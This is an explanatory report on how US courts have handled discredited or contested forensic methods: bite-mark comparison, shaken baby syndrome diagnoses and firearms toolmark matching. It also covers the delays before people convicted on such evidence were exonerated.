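Scientific rejection dates from 2009, when the National Academies' report found that nobody had established either of the two assumptions. The detection delay was 34 years counting from *Marx* and 55 counting from the cheese case. PCAST went further in 2016, advising the government not to spend much money trying to rescue the method because it thought the chances of success were low. The same year, the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body that investigates complaints about forensic evidence, recommended that courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until research supported them. A 2023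 review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology also found that the basic premises lacked support.

Trial judges still admitted bite marks. In 2013 a Manhattan judge, Maxwell Wiley, refused to exclude them from the murder case against Clarence Dean. In 2017 Jolene Kopriva, a judge in Blair County, Pennsylvania, did the same in the case of Paul Ross. New York and Pennsylvania both use the Frye standard of general acceptance, and practising odontologists accepted the method, although the scientists who had reviewed it did not.

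### What odontologists still defend

Odontologists who defend bite-mark comparison say that the worst errors came from a few reckless practitioners. They also argue that a comparison can clear a suspect whose teeth could not have made the mark, and that it is most useful when only a few people could have bitten the victim, as when a child is bitten at home. A suspected bite also shows police where to swab for saliva, which may contain DNA.

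The last of these is a good reason to look for bites, but the DNA test then makes the identification. The argument about a small group of suspects is more plausible, because an examiner choosing among three people in a house only has to tell three sets of teeth apart, whether or not every mouth in the world is unique. But the examiner must still recognise that a mark is a bite and allow for the way skin distorts it, and the photograph study suggests that examiners cannot reliably do even the first.

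Bite mark examiners now claim much less than they once did. The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies them, used to allow its members to testify that a suspect was "the biter". Since 2016 its guidelines have limited them to saying that they exclude the suspect, do not exclude the suspect, or cannot tell. But "not excluded" has the same weakness as the hair examiners' "consistent with", because nobody knows how many other people could not be excluded either.

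### Charles McCrory

In 1985 an Alabama jury convicted McCrory of murdering his wife, Julie. The prosecution's dentist, Richard Souviron, who was well known for testifying against the serial killer Ted Bundy, matched two small marks on Julie's arm to McCrory's teeth. Segura and Smith (2026) report in *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder* that McCrory's trial lawyer, Larry Grissett, brought his own dentist to court to listen, and that this dentist thought the testimony was preposterous.

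Souviron recanted in 2019, saying in a sworn statement that his identification had not been reliable. In 2021 prosecutors offered McCrory immediate release if he pleaded guilty. He refused and asked for a new trial. Two other odontologists then testified that the marks were not bites.

Alabama's courts turned McCrory down, partly because the jurors had seen the photographs and the cast and could have compared them without an expert. The court in *Marx* reasoned the same way, but the reasoning seems worse here because the mark in *Marx* was unmistakably a bite. McCrory's jurors would have had no reason to compare the two marks with anybody's teeth if an expert had not told them that teeth had made the marks.

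The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2024. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with that decision but wrote that the case raised difficult questions about whether existing remedies could correct convictions based on faulty science. She suggested that legislatures need not wait for the Court, since some states already have laws for reopening such cases.

Federal trial judge Austin Huffaker then vacated McCrory's conviction on 21 September 2026, calling the case against McCrory "thin" and bite-mark analysis "nothing more than rank speculation". He gave Alabama six months to begin a retrial or release McCrory. In October the state's attorney general asked him to reconsider. McCrory was still in prison on 28 October, according to Segura and Smith, and his lawyers' request for bond was undecided. His repair delay, measured from 2009, had reached 17 years, and he had been in prison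 for about 41. Other federal judges have given more weight to finality, as the Sixth Circuit did in the Ohio case of Danny Hill.

### Jimmie Duncan

Haley Oliveaux, a toddler, died in Louisiana in December 1993 while her mother's boyfriend, Jimmie Duncan, was looking after her. Duncan said he had left her in the bath and come back to find her under the water. Prosecutors said he had assaulted and drowned her. In 1998 a jury convicted him of first-degree murder, and he was sentenced to death.

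The bite-mark evidence against Duncan came from a pathologist, Steven Hayne, and a dentist, Michael West. The jurors never saw a video of West's examination, which surfaced later and shows him pressing a cast of Duncan's teeth into the child's body. If the cast made the marks, then a match between them is not evidence that Duncan bit the child, however good the matching method is. The case therefore involves more than an unsound technique. But when a technique has no measured error rate and no agreed test for what counts as a bite, this sort of conduct is hard to detect because the result looks like an ordinary match.

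A trial judge threw out Duncan's conviction in 2025, and he left prison on bail late that year. All seven justices of the Louisiana Supreme Court upheld the decision on 29 June 2026, according to *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner* (Webster, 2026). Justice Cade Cole wrote that the new evidence had undermined the core factual premises of the state's case. Another justice adopted an expert's description of the evidence as "scientifically indefensible", and Chief Justice John Weimer compared the prosecution to a witch trial. Webster counts Duncan as the tenth prisoner freed after a conviction that rested partly on evidence from West and Hayne.

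Eddie Lee Howard, one of the earlier nine, was also on death row, in Mississippi. In 2020 the Mississippi Supreme Court gave him a new trial, accepting that a bite-mark comparison cannot reliably identify a perpetrator. The court was deciding whether to reopen a case, not what evidence a trial judge may admit, but its ruling could reasonably count as the appellate exclusion that was still missing in 2018. If it does, the response delay was 11 years.

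### Three signs in a baby

A baby arrives at hospital limp, having a seizure or struggling to breathe. Doctors find blood under the dura, the tough membrane between the brain and the skull, and bleeding in the retinas at the back of the eyes. Lawyers and many doctors call these two findings, together with the disturbed brain function, the triad. If the baby has not been in a car crash or other serious accident, and tests show no disease, a doctor may conclude that somebody shook the baby.

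Like an arson investigator's opinion, a diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome may be the only evidence in court that a crime took place. If doctors assume that the baby would have collapsed immediately after being shaken, the diagnosis may also point to a culprit, because suspicion then falls on whoever was with the baby at the time.

Shaken baby syndrome began as an attempt to explain why some battered babies had bleeding around the brain but no mark on the head. In 1971 the British neurosurgeon Norman Guthkelch studied 23 children whose parents had assaulted them or were strongly suspected of it. Thirteen had subdural bleeding, and five of the children had no external head injury. He suggested that shaking had torn the bridging veins, which carry blood from the surface of the brain to larger vessels. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Darryl Nieves* (2025), his only experiment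 was to shake and strike a glass flask containing fluid and desiccated coconut.

Guthkelch relied partly on a 1968 study of whiplash by another neurosurgeon, Ayub Ommaya. Ommaya had strapped anaesthetised monkeys into a carriage and struck it from behind to imitate a 30-mile-an-hour crash. Some had bleeding around the brain although nothing had hit their heads. In 1972 and 1974 the radiologist John Caffey built on both papers and named the syndrome, drawing on old case reports and a *Newsweek* story about a nurse who had killed three infants. Some of his examples involved blows as well as shaking. Caffey admitted that the evidence was "manifestly incomplete and largely circumstantial", but thought it justified a national campaign to warn parents. A warning needs much less proof than a conviction, and it is good advice even if the theory is only partly right.

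### Can a person shake a baby hard enough?

In 1987 Ann-Christine Duhaime, also a neurosurgeon, tested the theory by having people shake dolls that had motion sensors in their heads. Shaking produced an average peak acceleration of about 9 g (nine times the acceleration due to gravity). Striking the dolls' heads against a surface produced about 428 g, some 46 times as much. The acceleration from shaking was well below the levels that had injured primates in earlier experiments. Duhaime also reviewed 48 hospital cases and found signs of a blow in all 13 children who had died. She concluded that the most severe cases usually involve an impact as well as shaking.

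A 2003 study that Duhaime worked on, using a different dummy, found that a one-foot fall onto a floor rotated the head more violently than shaking did. Engineers who dispute the diagnosis also argue that, because a baby's neck is weak, doctors should usually find neck damage too if shaking was violent enough to tear veins inside the skull.

Two founders of shaken baby theory later had doubts. In 2002 Ommaya complained that other researchers had relied on his monkey experiments without noticing that they simulated car crashes. Guthkelch wrote in 2012 that doctors could not infer abuse simply from bleeding around the brain and in the eyes, though he did not deny that shaking can injure a baby.

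The doctors' first objection is that the early dolls were unrealistic. Duhaime's 1987 doll had a hinged neck, so its head could only tip forwards and backwards. In 2017 Carole Jenny and colleagues used a more lifelike dummy whose head could move in every direction, and measured rotational accelerations about ten times those in Duhaime's study. The 2003 researchers themselves warned that nobody knew how much force a baby's brain can withstand, so their dummy could not show whether shaking was enough to cause injury. A threshold based on monkeys or adults may be far too high for a baby.

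This is a good answer to the claim that engineering has proved shaking harmless. It helps a prosecutor less, because the prosecutor has to show that shaking caused the injury. If nobody knows the injury threshold, the doll experiments cannot support either side.

Animal experiments have not filled the gap. John Finnie's group shook anaesthetised lambs in two studies. In the first, two of seven lambs had a small subdural bleed and two had slight retinal bleeding. In the second, the three lightest of nine lambs died within hours without any blow to the head, but the researchers found no retinal bleeding. Shaking can evidently kill a lamb, but these studies don't establish whether it produces the triad in a human baby. Finnie advised doctors to be cautious about diagnosing abuse without other evidence or a convincing admission.

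Doctors therefore rely heavily on confessions to shaking a baby. Some confessions are false, and a guilty person's partial confession could also mislead researchers, because someone who shook a baby and then threw it into a cot may admit only to the shaking. Witness accounts avoid some of these problems. In 2022 Kenneth Feldman and colleagues described 23 babies whom witnesses reportedly saw being shaken without impact. Five had all three signs, though two of them also had broken bones or other signs of abuse.

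Feldman's study is probably the best direct evidence that shaking alone can cause the triad. But a court also needs to know how often the triad appears in babies who weren't shaken, much as the FBI needed to know how often bullets from different melts match.

That figure is hard to estimate. Researchers usually compare children whom doctors have classified as abused with those classified as ill or accidentally injured. If the doctors used the triad to classify the children, it will look like excellent evidence of abuse whether or not it is. Julie Mack, a radiologist who testified for the defence in New Jersey, made this criticism. A Swedish government agency that assesses medical evidence reached a similar conclusion in 2016, finding only limited evidence linking the triad to shaking and too little to say how accurately the triad identifies it.

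Paediatric bodies answer that this misdescribes how they diagnose abuse. The American Academy of Pediatrics adopted the broader name "abusive head trauma" in 2009 but kept shaking as one of its causes. A 2018 consensus statement, endorsed by the academy and more than a dozen other societies, calls the triad a lawyers' invention. It says that a team of specialists considers the whole history, looks for fractures and bruises, and tests for diseases that could produce the same findings before diagnosing abuse. It also says that the diagnosis is not scientifically controversial, and it accuses defence experts of manufacturing a dispute that may persuade some parents that shaking is safe.

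Thorough testing can rule out some wrong explanations, but only those that doctors know about and can test for. A diagnosis by elimination is only as good as the list of alternatives, and the two sides disagree about what belongs on that list.

Shaken baby syndrome has no date of scientific rejection because the medical profession has revised the name and some of the reasoning but has not abandoned the diagnosis. Without that date, there is no starting point for measuring how long courts take to respond.

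### *State v. Nieves*

Darryl Nieves's son was born fifteen weeks early. In February 2017, when he was 11 months old, he went limp or stiff three times in two weeks, each time while his father was changing him or about to. Doctors found subdural blood of different ages and extensive bleeding in both retinas, but no bruises, fractures or neck injury. Gladibel Medina, a child-abuse paediatrician, diagnosed abusive head trauma after other specialists had found no disease that would explain the findings. Prosecutors charged Nieves with aggravated assault.

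At a five-day hearing, the state called only Medina. The defence called Mack, the biomechanical engineer Chris Van Ee and a paediatric neurologist. Mack and the neurologist thought that excess fluid around the brain, which is more common in premature babies, could explain what the scans showed. The trial judge excluded Medina's testimony. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld that decision six to one on 20 November 2025, together with a similar ruling in the case of another father, Michael Cifelli.

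New Jersey had recently moved to a test like Daubert, but these prosecutions were older, so Frye still applied. Justice Fabiana Pierre-Louis, writing for the majority, therefore had to decide whose acceptance counted. She held that the state had to show general acceptance in both medicine and biomechanical engineering. Many doctors accepted the diagnosis, but the state lost because it had conceded that engineers disagreed about whether shaking alone could cause the injuries, and it had not called an engineer.

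The exclusion covers only expert testimony that shaking without any impact caused the triad. Prosecutors may still present fractures, bruises and other evidence of abuse, and in a later case they may try to show that the testimony is reliable under the newer test. Both the majority and the defence's experts accepted that child abuse is real and that shaking is dangerous.

Justice Rachel Wainer Apter wrote in dissent that every major discipline that diagnoses and treats abusive head trauma endorses the diagnosis, and that the majority had let a handful of engineers veto it. She also disputed the majority's account that the theory began with Ommaya's monkey experiments. In 1860, the French doctor Auguste Ambroise Tardieu had linked bleeding around the brain to the killing of infants, and in 1946, Caffey had noticed that such bleeding often accompanied broken bones.

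Her account of the history is persuasive, but the majority's argument doesn't really depend on it. Whether a person can shake a baby hard enough to tear its veins is a question about forces, so engineers would have something to contribute even if Ommaya had never run his experiment. It is harder to justify excluding the evidence because engineers disagree among themselves. Their disagreement can block it because the Frye test looks at acceptance within each field and gives a judge no way to weigh one field against another. In the bite-mark rulings of 2013 and 2017, courts applied the same test and admitted a much weaker method.

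Wainer Apter's most practical objection is that doctors do not diagnose "shaking without impact". A baby thrown onto a mattress may have no mark on its head. In seven of the 13 deaths Duhaime studied, signs of a blow were found only at autopsy, and babies who survive do not have autopsies. Medina accordingly wrote "with or without impact" in the report. The majority replied that Medina had found no sign of an impact and that the research treats shaking with impact and shaking without it as very different. But if doctors often cannot tell the two apart, trial judges will struggle to apply the court's distinction.

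The dissent reported that no other court had excluded testimony supporting the diagnosis. Elsewhere, judges who had doubts generally ordered a new trial where jurors could hear both sides. In *People v. Lemons* (2024), for instance, Michigan's highest court reversed a murder conviction because the trial court had refused to hear Van Ee. The prosecution could still call its own doctors at the retrial.

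### Robert Roberson and the cases of 2026

Rulings in favour of convicted parents continued after *Nieves*. On 21 July 2026 a Georgia judge granted a new trial to Danyel Smith, who had been serving a life sentence since 2003 for the death of his infant son. Prosecutors appealed. Silva (2026) reports in *Father who spent decades in prison for baby's death granted bond* that Smith was allowed home in September under house confinement.

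On 29 September Ontario's appeal court acquitted Jennifer Gaskin of the manslaughter of her baby son. Two medical experts had told her trial that he died of shaken baby syndrome, which the court called "discredited", according to Alberga (2026), in *How has medical understanding of 'shaken baby syndrome' evolved?*. The American medical societies would not go that far, and neither did the majority in New Jersey.

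The medical history can matter as much as the general theory. Weill-Greenberg (2026), in *Shaken Baby Syndrome Has Been Largely Debunked. Courts Are Still Catching Up*, describes the case of Katie Smith, who is contesting her conviction for murdering her two-year-old son, Tucker. Before his final collapse in 2014, he had at least six seizures, which doctors had told his mother were harmless breath-holding spells. She told police that he was with a housemate when she heard a thud and found him unconscious. An earlier illness, a fall or an assault by somebody else could each explain such a case, and doctors cannot tell from the three signs which one occurred.

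The case with the most at stake is that of Robert Roberson, who has been on death row in Texas since 2003 for the murder of his two-year-old daughter, Nikki. Texas law lets prisoners challenge their convictions when the science has changed. In 2024 the state's highest criminal court granted a new trial on those grounds to Andrew Roark, whom a jury had convicted in 2000, because a jury hearing the new evidence would probably not have convicted him. In October 2025 the same court stopped Roberson's execution, which had been halted twice before, and told the trial court in Anderson County to reconsider his case in light of Roark's.

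The case has moved slowly since then. Roberson's lawyers filed their arguments in June 2026, but the state missed the judge's deadline and asked for more time, KTBB's *New development for death row inmate* reported. On 4 December, his lawyers told the court about Chandler Horak, a Texas man whose shaken-baby prosecution had ended in September. They said the prosecutor had dropped it after talking to a forensic expert and the state's medical examiner. KTBB's *Roberson's lawyers push for new hearing* reported that they were still asking for a meeting to set dates for a hearing.

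## Did judges change course after national scientific reviews?

The 2009 and 2016 reviews by American scientists, which rejected bite-mark comparison, also found shortcomings in firearms comparison, the matching of bullets and cartridge cases to a particular gun. Rulings on firearms comparison are the best evidence of the reviews' effect on judges because researchers have counted them. Judges changed, though less than the scientists wanted. They wrote many more opinions on the method and began to restrict what examiners could tell juries, but nearly all of them still let the examiners testify.

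### The reports of 2009 and 2016

Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences for the first review. The committee, which included forensic scientists, research scientists, lawyers and judges, examined the research on the reliability of the forensic disciplines. It found that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently tie a trace to one person. It rejected fingerprint examiners' claim that their method had a zero error rate. It thought firearms examiners could usefully narrow down the type of gun, but that nobody knew enough about how individual guns vary to say how many similarities make a match. Another Academy committee had written in 2008 that nobody had fully demonstrated that guns leave unique, repeatable marks.

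The second review began when President Obama asked PCAST what else would help ensure that forensic evidence was valid. PCAST consulted forensic scientists, reviewed more than two thousand studies and asked whether each method can work in principle (foundational validity) and whether examiners apply it reliably in practice. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, PCAST wanted more than one research group to have run "black-box" studies, in which examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know.

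DNA analysis met PCAST's standard for samples from one person or a simple mixture, but only within limits for complicated mixtures. Bite-mark and shoe-print comparison did not meet it. Firearms comparison fell short because only one suitable study existed, while fingerprint comparison passed because two groups had measured its errors. Fingerprint examiners had not proved much more accurate than firearms examiners. PCAST warned that the false-match rate for fingerprints could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another, and the equivalent figure for firearms was 1 in 46.

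Prosecutors and examiners objected strongly. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility. Firearms examiners complained that outsiders had not learned the basics of the work, and one of their committees published a list of errors it said PCAST had made in summarising the studies.

The complaint about outsiders is weaker against the 2009 report, which had similar doubts about firearms evidence, because forensic scientists sat on that committee. It also matters less for PCAST's main criticism, which was that researchers had designed their tests in a way that made them too easy, a flaw people can see without having examined a gun. Most studies gave examiners two sets of bullets to pair up, so every correct pair made the remaining ones easier. In one well-known study of this kind, examiners answered "inconclusive" in only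 8 of 7,605 comparisons. When researchers made each comparison independent, examiners gave that answer about a third of the time.

Prosecutors also argue that the method satisfies the Daubert standard. In a 2022 filing described in *U.S. v. Green* (2024), they said researchers can test it, it has peer review and governing standards, its field accepts it, and its error rate is low. Michael Mosman, a federal judge in Oregon, had answered a similar argument in 2020 by imagining a school for art experts. Its graduates use X-rays and carbon dating, publish in their own journal and rarely mistake an original for a forgery, but they make the final decision by listening to an inner voice. Mosman wrote that they could pass a superficial reading of *Daubert* without doing science.

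### How an examiner matches a bullet to a gun

When a gun fires, the firing pin dents the base of the cartridge, the bullet scrapes along spiral grooves in the barrel, and the empty case slams back against the breech. Each contact can mark the softer metal.

The examiner starts with class characteristics, the features the manufacturer chose, such as the calibre, the shape of the firing pin and the number of grooves. If these differ, the gun did not fire the bullet. If they agree, the examiner fires the gun in the laboratory, puts two test bullets side by side under a comparison microscope and looks for a pattern of fine lines that appears on both. The examiner then replaces one test bullet with the bullet from the crime scene and looks for the same pattern.

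These fine lines supposedly come from random imperfections in one gun. But a cutting tool can leave the same marks on a run of barrels before it wears down, and an examiner may mistake those shared marks for individual ones.

Most examiners follow the method of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, which lets them declare a match when the marks are in "sufficient agreement". The method does not set how many lines must agree, and defines agreement as sufficient when the chance that another tool made the mark is so remote that it is a "practical impossibility". PCAST called this circular, because examiners may declare a match when the agreement is sufficient, and it is sufficient when they are convinced of a match.

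Two examiners gave a fuller account of their method in the case that led to the Oregon Court of Appeals' *State v. Adams* (2025). To declare a match, an examiner must find that the marks agree better than the best agreement the examiner has ever seen between two different guns, and about as well as marks from two test shots from the suspect's gun. This standard is more than a feeling, but the first benchmark exists only in the examiner's memory, so nobody else can inspect it. A second examiner normally checks the result but may be using a different threshold.

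### A century of rulings

For *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), Garrett, Tucker and Scurich searched the legal database Westlaw for American rulings on whether to admit firearms comparison evidence, and added trial rulings where they could get them. They collected more than 300 rulings, dating from the 1870s to 2022, and divided the history into three periods.

Until the late 1920s, many judges were wary of firearms experts. In a California murder case that reached the state's highest court in 1906, the trial judge struck out an expert's testimony and let the jurors compare the bullets themselves.

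The second period began with Calvin Goddard, an army major who promoted the comparison microscope. In *Evans v. Commonwealth* (1929), Goddard testified that he had needed only one test to identify the defendant's pistol, and the jurors looked through his microscope. Kentucky's highest court approved, and judges across the country cited the case for decades. Examiners' claims grew bolder, and in 1985 Virginia's highest court let stand an examiner's statement that there was "no margin of error", leaving the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

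Garrett and colleagues found only seven rulings on firearms testimony from 1993 to 2000, although *Daubert* might have been expected to bring closer scrutiny in 1993. Nancy Gertner, a federal judge in Massachusetts, complained in 2005 that every court since *Daubert* had admitted the testimony, "sometimes without any searching review, much less a hearing". She admitted it too, because she expected an appeal court to reverse her otherwise. But she barred the examiner from saying that his match excluded every other gun in the world.

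Judges grew more sceptical in the third period. Garrett and colleagues found 188 rulings from 2000 to 2022, and more than half of all the rulings in their collection date from 2009 or later. They credit the scientific reports more than *Daubert*. The timing supports them only in part, because the number of rulings was already rising before 2009. *Daubert* also gave lawyers a reason to discuss error rates, so they probably needed both the legal test and a scientific report to show a judge.

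The collection is mostly published appeal opinions, so it misses most cases that were never appealed. Legal databases also hold more rulings from recent years than from earlier ones, which exaggerates the rise.

The count of rulings includes opinions that admitted the evidence as well as those that rejected it, so a rise in rulings does not necessarily mean a rise in exclusions. After PCAST reported, defendants brought more than eighty of the challenges in the collection, and at first almost all of them failed. Garrett and colleagues found 37 rulings that limited the testimony in some way. Even if all 37 came after 2000, they would make up only about a fifth of the rulings from those years.

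### *Tibbs* and the inconclusive answers

In November 2016, police in Washington, D.C., found a cartridge case at the scene of a killing. An officer had reported seeing someone throw away a pistol nearby, and an examiner concluded that this pistol had fired the cartridge. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), the defence asked Judge Todd Edelman to exclude that conclusion.

Edelman held a long hearing where both research scientists and firearms examiners testified. (One of the rulings study's three authors served as an expert in the case.) Edelman gave little weight to the examiners' journal, whose reviewers all belonged to the examiners' association. He also discounted the field's acceptance of the method, because the people accepting it made their living from it. He ruled that the examiner could say, at most, that the pistol "cannot be excluded" as the source.

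According to Garrett and colleagues, *Tibbs* was also the first case in which a judge considered how to count "inconclusive" answers in the accuracy studies. Edelman called this issue perhaps the most substantial problem with the research.

In the study that PCAST accepted, the Ames Laboratory in Iowa sent cartridge cases to 218 examiners. In 2,178 of the comparisons, the two cartridge cases came from different guns, so the right answer was "elimination". The examiners gave that answer 1,421 times, said "inconclusive" 735 times and wrongly declared a match 22 times.

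| How to treat the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as wrong | (22 + 735) ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

Some examiners count "inconclusive" answers as correct because they are not false statements. That is fair when a bullet is too damaged to compare, but the Ames researchers reported that poorly marked samples did not explain the large number of inconclusive answers in their study. Critics add that every pair had a right answer, and that examiners who knew they were being tested could avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" on the hard ones.

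PCAST left inconclusive answers out of the error rate because prosecutors mainly use definite conclusions. Its example was a method that gave 990 inconclusive answers and ten false matches in 1,000 trials. Counting every trial gives an error rate of 1 per cent, although the method was wrong every time it gave a definite answer.

Leaving out inconclusive answers seems the best choice for a juror who has just heard an examiner declare a match. The 34.8 per cent figure measures how often examiners failed to clear the wrong gun, which harms an innocent suspect, but not how often they declared a match to that gun. The 1.5 per cent figure could still be too low for real cases if examiners under pressure to help an investigation declare matches where they would have answered "inconclusive" in a test.

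The 1.5 per cent false-match rate applies only when the police have the wrong gun, and nobody knows how often that happens, so it is not the share of reported matches that are false. Mosman overlooked this when he took PCAST's upper estimate to imply a wrongful conviction in one of every 46 cases. The rate is also an average across examiners who differed widely. Five of the 218 made 20 of the 22 false matches.

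The Ames Laboratory and the FBI ran a second study, which found a false-match rate of about 2 per cent when inconclusive answers were left out. Its results on consistency were less reassuring. Examiners who saw the same items again repeated their earlier conclusion only 62 to 79 per cent of the time, and two examiners looking at the same items agreed only 31 to 68 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement was between three grades of "inconclusive", so it did not always mean that an examiner had matched the wrong gun. But however those grades are grouped, examiners disagreed with one another at least 22 per cent of the time. Garrett and colleagues think judges have neglected this result because *Daubert* mentions error rates but not consistency.

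Defenders of the method can point to a small 2022 study by Maddisen Neuman and colleagues. A laboratory mixed test items into its ordinary work so that examiners wouldn't know they were being tested, and eleven examiners made no false matches or false eliminations in 570 comparisons.

In a later case before Edelman, an outside check found an error in a crime laboratory's routine work. Washington's laboratory had reported that one gun fired the cartridges found at two killings. Prosecutors asked independent examiners to look, and they concluded that there were two guns. The laboratory's own examiners then agreed, but after meeting their managers they reported the result as "inconclusive". An audit found that the managers had acted to conceal the errors. The laboratory lost its accreditation and its firearms unit closed.

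### Changing the examiner's words

Most judges who accepted the criticisms did what Edelman did and restricted the examiner's wording. They chose very different limits.

| Ruling | The most the examiner could say |
|---|---|
| *Diaz*, federal court in California, 2007 | The gun fired the bullet to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" |
| *Glynn*, federal court in New York, 2008 | It is "more likely than not" that the gun fired it |
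| *Tibbs*, Washington, D.C., 2019 | The gun "cannot be excluded" |
| *Ross*, New York state court, 2020 | Whether the class characteristics agree |
| *Abruquah*, Maryland's highest court, 2023 | The marks are "consistent or inconsistent" with the gun |
| *Winfield*, Illinois trial court, 2023 | Nothing |

*Abruquah v. State* carries more authority than the others because it came from Maryland's highest court and binds every trial judge in the state. The Supreme Court of Maryland (2023) decided it 4–3 on 20 June, with Chief Justice Matthew Fader writing for the majority. The court held that the research did not support an unqualified statement that a particular gun had fired the bullets, but it did not ban firearms examiners from testifying.

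Such limits may not help much. "Reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" sounds cautious but has no agreed meaning, and in 2020 the Justice Department told its own examiners to stop using phrases like it unless a judge required them. "Consistent with" has the same weakness as in the hair cases, because jurors don't learn how many other guns would have left similar marks. If they also hear that police found the gun in the defendant's house, many will presumably conclude that it left the marks.

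Garrett, Scurich and William Crozier tested several wordings on mock jurors in 2020 and found that "cannot exclude" did influence verdicts. So a strict limit may work where a mild one does not. The American Statistical Association recommends that experts tell the jury when they have no statistical basis for saying how probable a match is. None of the limits in the rulings Garrett and colleagues reviewed required this.

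### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Duke University's law school has since expanded the rulings collection it hosts. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice, which announced the new version, says it also covers fingerprints and shoe prints, so researchers can now compare how judges treat the three methods. Reports of individual firearms cases show that courts remain divided.

The strongest ruling against the method so far is *State v. Adams*, which the Oregon Court of Appeals decided on 29 May 2025. After a shooting outside a Portland nightclub in 2018, police found a Taurus pistol in a house where they believed Odell Adams was living. Federal prosecutors tried him first, for possessing a gun as a felon. Mosman refused to let their examiner link the pistol to the cartridges, and the jury acquitted Adams. In the state trial, the judge admitted the match, and the jury convicted him of unlawful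 use of a weapon and criminal mischief. The charges and evidence differed between the trials, so the verdicts don't establish that the match made the difference, but they suggest why lawyers fight over admitting it.

The appeal court reversed the state convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the method was scientifically valid. It accepted that examiners do far better than chance and that a valid method may involve judgement. But it objected that examiners share no criteria for the final decision, so two who follow the method correctly may be doing different things.

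If *Adams* counts as the appellate exclusion for firearms comparison, the response delay was 16 years from the 2009 report. The detection delay was 80 years from *Evans* and over 130 from the earliest reported rulings. But the exclusion covers only testimony that prosecutors present as science. The court noted that Oregon sometimes admits an expert's practical experience on a different basis, and it did not decide whether an examiner could testify that way. Techdirt's *Oregon Appeals Court Says Bullet Cartridge Matching Is Just More Junk Science* reports that the state announced it would appeal.

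The ruling helped at least one other defendant, for whom the Oregon Court of Appeals later ordered a new trial without the firearms identification. But the court upheld two murder convictions in another case where the defendant had challenged the same method.

Maryland's courts have been working out what *Abruquah* requires. In June 2025 an appeal court applied it to reverse a murder conviction, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Md. Appeals Court Finds Toolmark Testimony Inadmissible*. Mealey's also reported two later rulings. Two months after the reversal, an appeal court approved testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes. In July 2026 an appeal court held that a man whose jury had reached its verdict before *Abruquah* was not automatically entitled to a new trial, because his lawyer had known that the admissibility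 of such testimony was in dispute. A defendant could therefore lose the benefit of *Abruquah* because he was tried before it was decided.

Federal judges have mostly kept admitting the evidence. In *US v. Graham* (2024), the judge cited the amended Rule 702 but used it only to limit the examiner to the Justice Department's approved wording. Mealey's reported that a federal judge in Florida allowed an examiner to tell a murder jury about a potential match in October 2025.

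Courts outside the United States have not necessarily been quicker. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026), the law professor Sara Gordon argues that Canadian judges have admitted firearms comparison evidence for nearly a hundred years without meaningful scrutiny.

Colorado may produce the next important decision. Colorado Lawyer's *People v. Rodriguez-Ortiz* reports that the state's court of appeals allowed a trial judge to admit a match without a hearing, partly because so many other courts had found the method reliable. In February 2026 the Colorado Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the method is admissible at all. In May the civil liberties group ACLU of Colorado (2026) and two innocence organisations argued that cross-examination cannot undo the effect of telling jurors that a bullet came from one particular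 gun. They asked the court to limit examiners to class characteristics or, at most, to saying that a gun cannot be excluded. The ACLU of Colorado lists the case as pending.

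## How long do people convicted on bad evidence wait to be cleared?

When a court limits an unreliable method, it mostly protects people who have not yet stood trial. People already convicted have to win relief one at a time. The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities, is the fullest record of those who succeed. It tries to list every exoneration in the United States since 1989.

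The Registry counts a person only if officials lift all the consequences of the conviction, at least partly because of new evidence of innocence, and no physical evidence of guilt remains unexplained. Cole, Meterko and colleagues (2022) concede in *The Contribution of Forensic and Expert Evidence to DNA Exoneration Cases* that these criteria exclude far more innocent people than they include guilty ones. If Charles McCrory had accepted the plea bargain Alabama offered him in 2021, he would have gone home that year and the Registry would not have counted him.

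### The recorded waits

The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 147 exonerations for 2024. The people cleared that year had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison, compared with 14.6 years for those cleared in 2023. False or misleading forensic evidence contributed to 42 of the 147 convictions, or 29 per cent.

For 2025 the Registry has so far found 97 exonerations, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. Forensic evidence contributed to 39 of them, or 40 per cent, according to the extracts in The Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026). That percentage is sharply higher than in 2024 because other exonerations fell by almost half, from 105 to 58, while forensic cases fell only slightly. One reason other exonerations fell so much is that the 2024 total included 17 Houston drug cases tied to a single police officer. Both years' figures are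 provisional, and the Registry has since raised its 2024 count to 158, of which 44 involved forensic evidence.

Few of these cases seem to involve dishonest scientists. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, reports that the Registry found misconduct by officials in 70 of the 2025 exonerations, mostly police or prosecutors who hid evidence or pressured witnesses. It found misconduct in the forensic work itself in only two.

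Time in prison can understate how long people wait to be cleared, because some are released years earlier. Sherman Townsend served nine years for a Minneapolis burglary and left prison in 2007, but he wasn't pardoned until 2025, 27 years after his conviction. Kerry Max Cook, whom Texas twice sentenced to death, was first convicted in 1978 and left prison in the 1990s, but no court declared him innocent until June 2024. The Registry's totals also leave out time in custody before trial, according to the Wrongful Convictions Blog's *Dean Gillispie Wins $45 Million for Wrongful Conviction*.

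Cole and colleagues measured the full wait from conviction to exoneration, using the Registry's data up to 2022. It averaged 11.6 years across all exonerations and 13.1 years when forensic evidence had contributed to the conviction. The difference is modest and may not be due to the forensic evidence, since the mix of crimes differs between the two groups.

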